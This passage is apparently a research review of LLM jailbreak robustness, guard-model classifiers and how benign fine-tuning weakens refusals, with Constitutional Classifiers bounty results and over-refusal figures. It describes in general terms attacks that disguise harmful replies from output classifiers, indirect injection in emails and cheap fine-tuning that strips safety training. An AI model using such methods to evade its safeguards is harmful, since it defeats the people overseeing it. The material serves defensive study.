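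HarmBench has no harmless requests, so some of the two Llama 2 models' robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse. They refused 87% and 91% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. How often the R2D2 model refuses harmless requests is unknown, but it scored somewhat lower than Mistral's own chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (6.0 compared with 6.5).

### What adversarial training adds to size

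Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size and training separately in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two model families, Pythia from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tests used classifiers fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam or comparing replies for harmlessness, which makes them particularly relevant to guard models. The attack success rates in these tests do not depend on a judge's opinion of a reply, because an attack counted as successful only if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly.

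Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

The result was clearer in the one test of refusal, where larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently more robust when the attack was added to a harmful request. Their developer had already safety-trained these models, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones learned more from that training.

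In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current version of each classifier, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total compute, because each round used more. If the attack is known and the compute budget is fixed, a small model is therefore more efficient to harden.

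After training against attacks that add text to the end of a prompt, larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers moved the text slightly earlier. Small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute that each side needs. If *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* is the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, the relationship is roughly

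*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

where *k* and *s* depend on the model. In the spam test, *s* was below 1 for every size. Suppose it is 0.5. Doubling the defender's compute then multiplies the attacker's necessary compute by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains ground.

With the same adversarial training, larger models took more resources to attack, which shifted the balance between attack and defence toward the defender. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. This extrapolates from tests of one defence on models with at most 12 billion parameters.

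### Newer comparisons of small and large models

Recent results are also mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The larger model's size could explain its lower rate. But attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, so two models of similar size from different developers differed much more than the two Llamas did. Differences in safety training are a plausible explanation, since Mistral has described an early 7-billion-parameter release as intentionally unmoderated.

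*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute needed for a successful attack on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Attacks on the larger models took more compute, but those models were not correspondingly more robust, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. When an attacker has to run the model repeatedly, some of the increase arises because each attempt on a larger model uses more compute, which may make little difference to a well-funded attacker.

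Other studies disagree about even the direction of the effect. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reviews several of them:

- Among models distilled from DeepSeek, GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.
- In a study of 63 small models, one family's 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times as easy to attack with direct requests as its 12-billion-parameter model.
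- Another study found that most small models were weaker than large ones, and that size mattered more under jailbreaks than under direct requests.

Differences in post-training, the stage after pretraining, may explain why some of these findings conflict. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that use a model's gradients or output probabilities, but that vulnerability rose less with size in GPT models. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's more extensive refusal training. That explanation is reasonable but unproven, since the two developers' models differ in many other ways. If it is right, size helps mostly when the safety training is good enough for a larger model to learn from.

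Small differences in these studies deserve little trust. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* cites a large audit in which the models that judge whether a jailbreak worked did only slightly better than chance under typical attack conditions. Success rates for the same replies can also vary widely depending on the judge.

### Trained classifiers around a large model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect a large answering model with separately trained guards. The "constitution" is a policy that lists permitted content as well as forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company's researchers turned it into training data:

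1. A model without harmlessness training wrote requests in every category of the policy, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. The researchers varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known types of jailbreak. They also had a model devise new attacks.
3. They added harmless queries from contractors to limit false alarms.
4. They fine-tuned one language model to judge requests and another to judge replies. The second predicts, after each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful, and can stop it partway.

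An early version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

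On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without harmlessness training and 14% for one with it. Adding the request classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The specialised classifiers therefore lowered the rate much more than the answering model's own training did. However, the version with both classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for release.

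A more practical version covered chemical weapons and used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model than the one they guarded. In a test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, of types not used to vary the training data, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

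The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guard, with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples from the training data. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less. This is strong evidence that a specialized model works better than a prompted general one, although the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have inflated the classifiers' measured advantage.

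When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on identical data, the larger ones still caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. More training data and more kinds of variation also helped. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, so the Haiku classifiers may be larger than most of the specialists discussed so far.

### Cheaper classifiers and harder tests

Anthropic later attacked a system of the same design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a longer text. Others got the answering model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. Such attacks can also make the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers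 could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It used more compute, so the researchers next put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a linear probe did the first check with almost no extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined that classifier's score with the probe's.

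In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Compute figures are relative to the older classifiers, not the answering model.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
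| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is far more certain than the final system's lead in robustness. At the older classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance. The systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests, so the rates are not perfectly comparable.

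On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of two separately run classifiers, which suggests that activations contain information that the text classifiers miss. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Adaptive testing, in which attackers adjust their methods to the defence they face, has repeatedly broken published defences that had looked strong, including the two-classifier system. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That result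 applies to questions about a few kinds of weapon, where the forbidden material is unusually well defined. Blocking fraud or harassment would require much finer distinctions between harmful and harmless requests.

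## Guard models on new policies, prompts and domains

Anthropic trained its classifiers to enforce one policy and tested them on that policy. Other developers release guard models for general use, and a bank or hospital that adopts one usually has its own rules, users and subject matter. The guard's lead on familiar benchmarks matters little to such a customer unless it also holds in the customer's setting.

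Many guard models read a written policy in their prompt, so in principle a customer can switch policies just by replacing the text. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They compared five guards with the general models they were built on, and gave every model a list of forbidden categories along with each prompt. The familiar policy used the 12 categories of Aegis 2.0, a newer version of Nvidia's safety dataset. These categories follow a widely used list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. The unfamiliar policy came from financial services and had eight categories, including breaches of impartiality, disclosure of confidential information and financial misconduct.

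Each cell in the table gives the guard's F1 first and its base model's second. The last column shows how well each model named the categories that a forbidden prompt violated.

| Guard | Familiar policy | Financial policy | Naming the financial category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
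| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.43 |

On the financial policy, four of the five base models were better than their guards at telling forbidden prompts from permitted ones. The scores of those four changed by at most 4 points between the two policies, while their guards' scores fell by 2 to 19 points. The exception was the smallest pair, in which neither model did well. The untuned 1-billion-parameter Llama flagged almost everything, catching 98% of the violations with a precision of only 0.38.

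The guards did worse mainly because they missed violations. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 55% of them and the general Llama caught 83%, with nearly the same precision (0.80 and 0.79). ShieldGemma 2B caught 48% and raised almost no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more. Liu and colleagues scored only the models' verdicts, so they did not test this.

Four of the five guards named the category better than their base models, though three of those four did so by only 3 points. The general 8-billion-parameter Llama tended to list categories that did not apply, with a precision of 0.41 compared with 0.74 for its guard. But on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that models should refuse, which mixes familiar categories with new ones, the base model named categories better in all five pairs.

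Factors other than guard training may have affected these comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter Llama already beat its guard on the familiar policy, so the guard had no advantage that a new policy could remove. Liu and colleagues also describe Llama Guard 3 as built from the Llama 3.1 base model, yet they compare it with the instruction-tuned version, which has had other training. The ShieldGemma comparisons are better controlled, because Google made those guards from the same instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models they are compared with. Each guard and its Gemma model scored about the same on the familiar policy but differed by 10 to 16 points on the financial one. Their instructions still differed, since ShieldGemma checks one category at a time and the general models received the whole list. ShieldGemma's training also covered only four kinds of harm, so the Aegis policy was not entirely familiar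 to it. The results are still strong evidence that a guard can fail to apply a new policy even when the policy is in its prompt.

### Lost general skill

Liu and colleagues suspect that the guards had memorised the policies in their training data. A guard always trained on the same categories can learn to identify unsafe prompts without using the policy. Safety training may also weaken a model's general ability to match a text with an unfamiliar label.

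*GLiNER Guard* offers a small test of that second explanation. Its 209-million-parameter Omni version started from GLiNER2, a general encoder that accepts any list of labels, and the developers fine-tuned it on about 467,000 safety and privacy examples. Afterwards, its accuracy fell from 70% to 59% at identifying what bank customers wanted from 77 options, and from 86% to 74% at judging whether a film review was positive. The developers' two smaller guards scored 1% and 8% on the banking questions, but they never had the general training, so their scores are not evidence about forgetting.

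This evidence is indirect because neither task involves a safety policy. But a customer who adds a category to such a guard relies on the same skill, and the paper recommends Omni over the smaller versions for custom policies because Omni retained more of that skill.

### Training on policies that change

If guards fail because the policy never varied in training, varying it should help. Liu and colleagues' method, Augmented Policy Training, does this in five steps:

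1. Take 24,096 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 training data, with their labels and the original policy.
2. Copy each unsafe prompt and delete between one and five categories from the copy's policy at random, keeping at least one that the prompt violates. Renumber the remaining categories and correct the label to match, so that a question about illegal drugs might move from category 5 to category 3.
3. Give each safe prompt to a larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ask for a stricter policy that would forbid it. The model either rewrites the guidelines of an existing category or adds a new one, and the copy's label changes to "unsafe".
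4. Some prompts are so harmless that no sensible policy would forbid them. For these, delete categories at random and keep the label "safe".
5. Fine-tune the small model on the originals and the copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

The researchers call steps 2 and 4 category deletion and step 3 guideline editing. In one example, a user asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal, which is safe under the original policy. Claude added a category on the ethical treatment of animals, and the question became a violation. The small model therefore receives the same question with two different verdicts, and which one is right depends only on the policy.

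The researchers applied the method to two small general models and compared it with plain fine-tuning on the Aegis data. They again report F1 scores.

| Model and training | Familiar policy | Financial policy | Naming the financial category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, augmented | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
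| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, augmented | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

After training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model matched Granite Guardian 8B on the financial policy and beat Llama Guard 3 8B by 18 points. It had far more room to improve than Gemma because it flagged nearly everything before training. The untuned Gemma model already scored 0.81, so the method did little more than reverse the loss in performance from plain fine-tuning. For a customer with a competent small model and a new policy, this training mainly helps the model name categories and apply the familiar policy, and hardly helps it spot new violations.

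Plain fine-tuning almost destroyed both models' ability to name the financial categories, although it raised their scores for naming the Aegis ones to 0.80. It also worked least well where the new policy differed most from the old one. The plainly fine-tuned Llama missed 92% of violations of financial impartiality, compared with 45% for the augmented version and 39% for the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama.

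Both kinds of alteration were necessary. Duplicating the training examples gave the Llama model a score of 0.67 on the financial policy, so extra data alone did not help. Category deletion alone gave 0.77. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67 because the model caught every violation but half of its flags were wrong, a natural result of edits that only change "safe" to "unsafe".

The full method is still one-sided in the same way. Category deletion always leaves a rule that the unsafe prompt breaks, so the model is never trained on a prompt that becomes acceptable because a customer dropped a rule. Liu and colleagues left out such examples because an unsafe prompt may break several rules at once, which makes a reliable edit harder to automate. A guard trained this way may adapt better to stricter policies than to looser ones, such as a policy for a security company whose staff need to discuss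 malware.

The financial policy was also not completely unseen, because the researchers used 800 other prompts labelled under it to check their models during development. They did not train on those prompts, but the results could have influenced their choices. On two other benchmarks, on medical ethics and government regulation, the augmented Llama caught 99% and 77% of the harmful prompts, compared with 68% and 61% for Llama Guard 3 8B. However, neither benchmark contains safe prompts, and the untuned Llama caught 95% and 90% by flagging prompts freely. Llama Guard 3 8B was about twice as good at naming the categories on both.

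### Public prompts and novel ones

A guard's policy can also stay the same while the requests differ from those it was trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Young suggests that this may be due to benchmark contamination, the presence of test items in the guards' training data.

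The difference in scores may also reflect the mix of prompts, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the novel ones. A guard that flagged everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the novel set, while a guard that rarely flags anything would score much lower on the novel set even if it behaved the same way on both. The last two columns of the table correct for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. These estimates assume that each guard did equally well on harmless prompts in both sets, and they could be off by several points because the novel set has only ten harmless prompts.

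| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
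| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The correction removes nearly all of the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed most harmful prompts in both sets. A large drop remains for Qwen3Guard, which caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but three in ten novel ones. No mismatch in the share of harmless prompts could produce a loss that large.

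The two sets also contain different kinds of request. Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, or well-known jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Most of the novel prompts are polite questions in a business or research setting, and some look innocent. One is a question about how a company would detect gradual wear in its machinery. In another, a customer wants a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard's policy against violence, fraud and hate may not forbid a plea for a late refund, so some of the recorded misses are probably disagreements about what counts as harm.

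Contamination may well have inflated the public scores, though Young accepts that the test cannot prove it. Even without contamination, a guard could recognise open requests and miss disguised ones. A better test would use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones, with the same share of harmless items. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to treat a high score on public jailbreaks as a poor guide to how a guard handles subtler requests.

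Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall in accuracy, at 6.5 points, and Young recommends it for settings where new attacks are likely. But it flagged only half of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The scoring program apparently found no usable verdict for the rest, well over a third. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it, for example by writing a sample of fake news when asked for one. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6% of responses. Only guards that generate text can fail this way, which is one argument for using encoders.

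Young also found that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family. ShieldGemma 2B had an overall accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 54.7% for the 9B version, and Llama Guard 3 1B had 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version. The Llama Guard result mostly reflects how often each model flags prompts. The smaller model mishandled 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one 3%. With harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally, the two score about the same, at 61% and 60%. ShieldGemma 2B's lead is more meaningful, because it caught more harmful prompts with a similar rate of false alarms. But the 9B version was ahead by about three prompts on the novel set, so smaller guards don't appear to cope better with new requests.

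The wording of a guard's instructions can change its rank. Young tried seven templates on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider gap than the one between it and the larger ShieldGemma.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Writing new prompts is expensive, and the results depend on what the writer considers harmful. Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no new prompts because it trains a detector on all but one of a group of existing datasets, then tests it on the one left out. When Fomin tested probes for malicious prompts this way, their accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on which dataset was left out.

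The make-up of the data helps explain the gap. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two datasets that shared the same prompts about protecting a password, since leaving out only one of them would not have been a fair test. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. In those 11, a probe can get a prompt's label right just by recognising which dataset it came from. The probe can therefore learn the style of each collection instead of the signs of an attack, and still score well on an ordinary test that uses held-back prompts from the same collections.

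Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. Of the features that most influenced the probes, 28% depended on which datasets were in the training mixture. These results concern probes, but a guard model fine-tuned on a similar mixture could learn the same shortcuts. RouteGuard and the single models Mo and colleagues compared it with also lost accuracy on datasets held out of training.

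General models can also miss new kinds of attack. Fomin tested Llama Guard, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a general Llama model acting as a judge on indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Each caught only between 7% and 37% of the attacks. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, so a larger general model might have done better.

FaithLens, the hallucination detector, held up better on unfamiliar data, perhaps because what counts as harmful varies more between settings than what counts as support for a claim.

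### From social media to chatbots

The first widely used toxicity detectors were trained on online comments and transferred poorly to chatbot conversations. *ExpGuard* reports F1 scores for older tools and newer guard models on OpenAI's moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a 2023 set of real chatbot messages.

| Detector | OpenAI moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 68.4 | 31.9 |
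| Perspective | 70.5 | 28.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 79.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.1 | 53.7 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| ExpGuard, 7B | 77.3 | 74.7 |

ToxicChat's low base rate reduces F1 for any detector, but it cannot fully explain the older tools' lower scores there. WildGuard and ExpGuard, whose training included conversations with chatbots, scored almost as well on ToxicChat as on the other dataset. Older tools look mainly for abusive language, so they can miss harmful requests made in civil words. Training on chatbot conversations fixed most of the problem, at least for these two guards.

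### Rules for particular professions

In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested guards in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and computer code. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including companies' codes of conduct and the European Union's AI Act. A model with few restrictions then wrote prompts that broke each rule, and small edits turned them into harmless prompts on the same subject. The resulting pairs are difficult to classify, but a prompt can have the wrong label if it doesn't break the rule it was written to break.

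The table shows F1 for six of the 19 guards. One of them uses OpenAI's general model GPT-4o to reach its verdicts.

| Guard | Messaging and posting platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-based guard | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
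| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.7 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |

Here the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, a small specialist, beat a guard built on GPT-4o, a large general model, in every domain except social media, often by a wide margin. Specialists therefore don't always fail on unfamiliar rules. A larger Granite Guardian also held up best on Liu and colleagues' financial policy, so the breadth of a guard's training probably matters a great deal. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors might close the gap.

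The same guard can score very differently on two tests in the same field. ShieldGemma 9B scored 1.9 on finance in this benchmark and 70 on Liu and colleagues' financial prompts. The two tests use different prompts, and the policy text supplied with them may matter as much. A customer can learn little from a published "finance" score without knowing which prompts and policy text the test used.

A company that updates its guard model has to test it again on its own rules, because a newer version can score lower than an older one on some of them. On the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, average F1 across 23 categories rose from 29.4 for Meta's first Llama Guard to 60.5 for the fourth. F1 on misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2, but F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth. On the EU AI Act, the fourth version scored far below the second.

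Kang and colleagues also report that smaller guards sometimes beat larger ones, though the Llama Guard example is again weak. Llama Guard 3 1B averaged 48.5 and the 8B version 42.3. But half of the prompts are unsafe, and the 1B model's precision and recall were both close to 50% in most domains, which random guessing would also achieve. The 8B model missed more violations, but its flags were usually more reliable. The Granite Guardian comparison is more believable, with the 3B model at 77.4 and the 5B at 74.9, although the two are nearly the same size.

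Guards that did well on new domains could still be vulnerable to attack. The researchers took unsafe prompts that five leading guards had all flagged and added text designed to evade detection. The attacks worked 19.8% of the time against WildGuard, 64.5% against the GPT-4o guard and 92.8% against Granite Guardian 5B, which had been among the best guards across domains.

### Adding a domain without losing the rest

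A company can also train a guard for its own field, though this risks making the guard worse at everything else. *ExpGuard* did this for finance, medicine and law, using harmful prompts that GPT-4o wrote around 2,646 technical terms. One prompt is a request for ways to obscure "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading investors, and a guard that doesn't know the term has no basis for flagging it.

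The 7-billion-parameter ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3 on its developers' own test of professional prompts, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard. On six public prompt benchmarks, ExpGuard averaged 85.7 and WildGuard 84.2. The developers then retrained ExpGuard several times, leaving out a different part of its data each time.

| Training data | Professional prompts | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3 | 85.7 |
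| Without the professional data | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Without real users' conversations | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Without human-written safety data | 93.4 | 81.3 |

Almost all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on professional prompts came from its professional training data. Adding that data did not hurt performance on other prompts, because nearly two-thirds of the training set was still general. When the developers removed the human-written examples, the guard's score fell 4.4 points on the public benchmarks but stayed the same on the professional prompts, so a company that tested only on its own domain would have missed the loss.

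ExpGuard's 93.3 is also somewhat inflated. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so they share a style as well as a subject, and banking professionals checked only the finance labels. Real questions from bankers, doctors and lawyers could differ more from the training data.

Knowledge of a field alone did not protect ExpGuard from jailbreaks in that field. When the developers disguised harmful professional prompts with four attack methods, ExpGuard did only marginally better than WildGuard. Adding 270 disguised professional prompts to its training data put it clearly ahead of every other guard they tested. However, those 270 prompts came from one of the four attack methods, so ExpGuard had already trained on at least one of the methods used to test it.

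## What later fine-tuning does to safety training

ExpGuard's developers kept general safety data in the training mix, but many companies fine-tune models without safety data. A software firm might train a chat model on its own code, or a tutoring company might train one on maths problems. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that taught the models to put obedience first, but had no openly harmful content, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets,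 such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusals, though less.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on benign data can weaken safety training, but did not test them. The new data might make a model forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to refuse. The repair depends on the cause, because a model that has forgotten what is harmful has to learn it again, while one that still recognises harm only has to start refusing again.

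### 138 benign fine-tunes

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, covering eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used five benign datasets for fine-tuning: three sets of instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and, for programming, Code-Alpaca), school maths problems from GSM8K and medical exam questions from MedQA.

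The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 1,600 examples from each dataset. They did this three times with different random seeds, for a total of 120 runs. In another 18 runs, they fine-tuned all the parameters of two of the models on the three instruction datasets. They then gave each model 288 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and a language model judged whether each answer complied. A second judge agreed with 98.1% of these verdicts.

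The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the LoRA models complied with, averaged over the three seeds. The last model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
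| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 runs. Among the first seven models in the table, Alpaca had this effect in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths and medical data mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose from 1% to 28% after training on maths problems.

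Adjusting every parameter did more damage than LoRA, raising compliance to 54–84% for Llama-3.1-8B and 41–71% for Qwen3-8B.

### Where the refusal is lost

When a user sends a request to a chat model, software adds a few fixed tokens to mark the start of the model's turn. Cao and colleagues compared the model's activations at two points. At the last token of the request, the model has processed everything the user asked. At the last of the fixed tokens, it is about to produce the first word of its answer. The comparison had four steps:

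1. In the original model, the researchers trained linear probes at both points to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones.
2. They froze the probes and applied them to new requests in every fine-tuned version of the model. A probe retrained on each version would show only that the information was still there in some form, while a frozen one shows whether it is still there in the same form.
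3. They measured how far apart the probe's scores were for the two kinds of request, using *d′* = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) ÷ spread of the scores.
4. They divided *d′* in the fine-tuned model by *d′* in the original. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before.

At the last token of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it fell to a median of 0.38 in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 0.87 in the others. In the weakened models, scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The gap between the means shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by 30%, which together give a ratio of about 0.4 (0.53 ÷ 1.3).

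Even at this second point, the probe still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But at its original threshold, it now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they updated the model underneath a probe, but their threshold produced false alarms instead of misses.

For individual requests too, a low score makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. On the scale used here, 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Alpaca training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score just before the answer from 0.65 to 0.01 on a request for tools that collect email addresses, and the model then complied. A request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused it. A request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home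 fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused.

These results are strong evidence against simple forgetting. The models still encoded that a request was harmful, and those whose compliance had risen more kept less separation just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87). The results do not show that the loss of separation causes the compliance, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that it does. A probe can find information that the model does not use. Fine-tuning also disturbs other information at that point. A probe for whether a request was long or short kept only 0.58 of its separation in the weakened models and 0.72 in the others, although length is unrelated to harm.

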